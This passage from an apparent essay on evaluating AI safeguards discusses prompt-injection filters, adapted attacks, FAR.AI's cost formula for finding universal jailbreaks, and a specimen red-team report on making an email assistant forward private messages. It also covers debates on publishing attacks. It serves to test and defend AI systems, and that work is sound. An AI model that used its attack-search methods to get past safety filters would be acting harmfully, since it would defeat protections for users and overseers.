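| PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0% | 71% | −1.37 |

The result for PIGuard is misleading because its *U* comes from a weak ready-made template, whereas the adapted attack succeeded on every task without a defence. Using 100 per cent as *U* gives a surviving protection of 0.29. For SkillSonar, the choice of attack for *U* hardly matters. The adapted attacks succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time without a guard, which gives a surviving protection of 0.64. A tester should therefore run both attacks without the defence, publish both success rates, and rely on the ratio only if the two rates are close.

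The ratio is undefined when *U* − *S* is zero. This happened with GPT-5 Mini, where the template never worked with or without Spotlighting, even though Spotlighting reduced the adapted attack's success from 75 to 47 per cent. Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. With 100 independent tasks in each of the three tests, the 95 per cent interval around a ratio of 0.4 runs from about 0.25 to 0.55. *A* is only the best result these testers achieved, so a later attack can lower the ratio.

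### What "more than $14.2k" means

An evaluation can also report what an attack costs. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak for a given model and field of misuse. Their attacker already has FAR.AI's software and tries random combinations of its building blocks, called candidates, one after another:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

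The price per attempt is what the model's owner charges for processing the request and the answer.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how sure the attacker wants to be that it works. Timm and colleagues use 103 attempts to establish that a candidate works on at least 75 per cent of requests. A sensible attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. If 5 per cent of candidates pass this screen and go on to the other 95 attempts, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate.

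The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If 10 in 1,000 would pass both stages, the attacker can expect to try 100.

The last factor raises the estimated effort of an attack when the successful candidates share many building blocks, since ten variations on one idea are really one weakness. This correction is debatable, because someone who draws candidates at random finds the first success just as soon, on average, whether or not the successes resemble one another. Near-duplicates make the estimate less certain but don't increase the expected effort.

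With a price of 10 cents and a correction of 1.5, the example comes to 0.10 × 12.75 × 100 × 1.5, or about $191. The real estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the four fields where random search found universal jailbreaks. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much. FAR.AI's main figures of $58 and $278 are lower because they are averages over all the jailbreaks found, while the estimates above are for an attacker who needs only one.

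No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead assume the highest success rate that would still have had a 5 per cent chance of producing no successes, and report the cost as more than $14.2k. This figure is right-censored, like the lifetime of a defence that nobody has broken yet. A search that stopped after a limited number of candidates can't establish that no jailbreak exists, so it can't show that the models are secure.

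The bound applies only to this pool of attacks. The random search tried 1,000 of more than 100 million possible combinations, all static, so the bound does not cover an attacker who adapts to the model's answers, invents a new method or buys a finished jailbreak. Skill matters even within the pool, since the expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok.

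The figure is also an average. If the expected cost is exactly $14,200, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding after spending $1,420 or less. The novices in the example safety case have up to $30,000 each, so an expected cost of $14,200 would not by itself prevent them from finding a jailbreak.

The bound of "more than $14.2k" also cannot be used to rank the models that reached it. It is the same for Claude and GPT in all five fields and for Grok and Gemini in biology, although by the formula it should vary with each model's price. The automatic grader did worst in biology, where it missed 20 of 60 successful attacks, compared with 11 per cent in cyberattacks, so the bound is less convincing in biology.

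### A specimen report

Readers can't judge from success rates alone how long a result will stay true. The report should also state what the attackers knew, because if they had never seen the design, some of the measured robustness may come from secrecy. It should give the hours, attempts and money they spent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends counting calls to the target model separately from calls to the models that write and grade the attacks, since two attacks with the same number of answers can differ greatly in cost.

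A report should give attack success at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it was still rising when the testers stopped. If part of the defence is secret, the report should cover how quickly the owner can replace that part and what happens if it leaks. It should also include the test date and the exact version tested.

Finally, the owner should list in advance the events that would make the result out of date. In 2024 the AI Security Institute included the discovery of new ways round safeguards among the outside developments that matter for testing. The list should also include changes to the defence itself and confirmed breaches. The owner should also set a date after which the result will count as out of date regardless, in case something important happens that nobody notices.

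This specimen is for an imaginary email assistant with a filter against prompt injection:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Assistant 4.1 with filter 3.2, tested 2 to 13 November 2026 |
| Attacker's goal | Make the assistant forward a private message to an outside address |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full design and code of the filter, but not its secret word |
| Success on 100 tasks | No defence 80%; static attack 5%; adapted attack 50% |
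| Adapted attack with no defence | 82% |
| Surviving protection | 0.4 (95% interval about 0.25 to 0.55) |
| Effort | Two testers, 60 hours in all; up to 200 attempts per task; $900 in model charges |
| Adapted success by budget | 12% after 10 attempts, 38% after 50, 49% after 100, 50% after 200 |
| Dependence on secrecy | 58% adapted success if the secret word leaks; replacing it takes an hour |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 78% without the filter, 74% with it |
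| Time to repair | Five days from report to fix in the last drill |
| Retest | After any change to the model, filter or tools; after a breach; when someone publishes an attack on a similar filter; by 13 February 2027 at the latest |

A vendor could truthfully advertise, based on the same tests, that the filter stops 95 per cent of known attacks, but the table shows that testers who had studied the filter succeeded on half of the tasks. Their success rate had almost stopped rising by 100 attempts, so more attempts of the same kind would probably help little, but a different kind of attack might work better.

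### Should temporary protection count?

Carlini and colleagues would give the filter no credit for the 45 points it lost. They want defenders to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, one who searches until they find the best attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also trust a defence only after it has been tested against an optimal attacker. One reason is that ordinary testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker can search for that input deliberately. Worst-case performance is also a more stable measure, because it doesn't depend on who is attacking this year.

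However, real attackers are often far from optimal. Many spammers never adapted to greylisting, and Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers were slow to replace their old exploits. An owner who rejected greylisting because spammers could easily get past it would have received a lot of spam that it would have blocked. Carlini and colleagues themselves accept that a defence for a particular spam detector needs a different evaluation from one that measures the worst case for a self-driving car.

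Delay can also be valuable if people use it to prepare. The cost of reproducing an AI capability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner argues that trying to contain a dangerous capability indefinitely would therefore require ever more intrusive controls and still fail. Toner proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the period between the first sign that leading models will have a capability and the time when malicious people can easily get it. During that period governments could, for example, help power companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

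AISI uses the same idea to defend imperfect safeguards, though the delay they provide ends once a comparable model without safeguards becomes available. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a way to make models already in circulation much more dangerous.

The two sides are partly answering different questions: whether a defence is robust, and whether to switch it on this month. Its novelty advantage should count only towards the second. Temporary protection should count in a safety argument only if the owner can say how long it will probably last and what will happen before it ends, as the example safety case tries to do. By that standard, it can count for a hosted model that its owner can repair, but not for a cloaked photograph, which somebody can copy today and identify years later.

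### Should researchers publish adapted attacks?

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their automated attack, but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous because developers would keep releasing defences that only appear robust. Carlini and colleagues also want developers to publish their defences, including the code and trained models. The researchers who re-examined the 2018 image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Only about one paper re-evaluates old defences for every ten that propose new ones.

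The objection is that a published attack saves the next attacker most of the work. It did so for AISI's testers when they could use a public weakness, and for the Tensor Trust players who reused attacks that had beaten them. In the example safety case, jailbreaks that people find and share after release are a main reason risk can rise, even if the people who find them mean no harm.

All of this concerns how easy attacks become, not how much harm they cause. Nobody seems to have measured whether publishing an attack on a language model leads to more misuse or, over a longer period, to less. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well over time because companies block them. But the underlying methods still work when reworded, so a general description of a method is useful to attackers too.

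Researchers do not have to publish everything at once. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before release, published the results without the working jailbreaks, and offers the full version to governments and established researchers on request. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers publish their safeguard assessments in redacted form if necessary. Redacted reports keep most of the benefit for buyers, who need the success rates and the amount of effort an attack took more than the attack itself. Outside researchers lose more, because they can't check a result without the attack that produced it.

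The case for waiting to publish an attack is strongest when a company can repair its model quickly, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The developer of an open model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting gives those users time to switch to something else, but the attack will be just as effective against the downloaded copies when it comes out.
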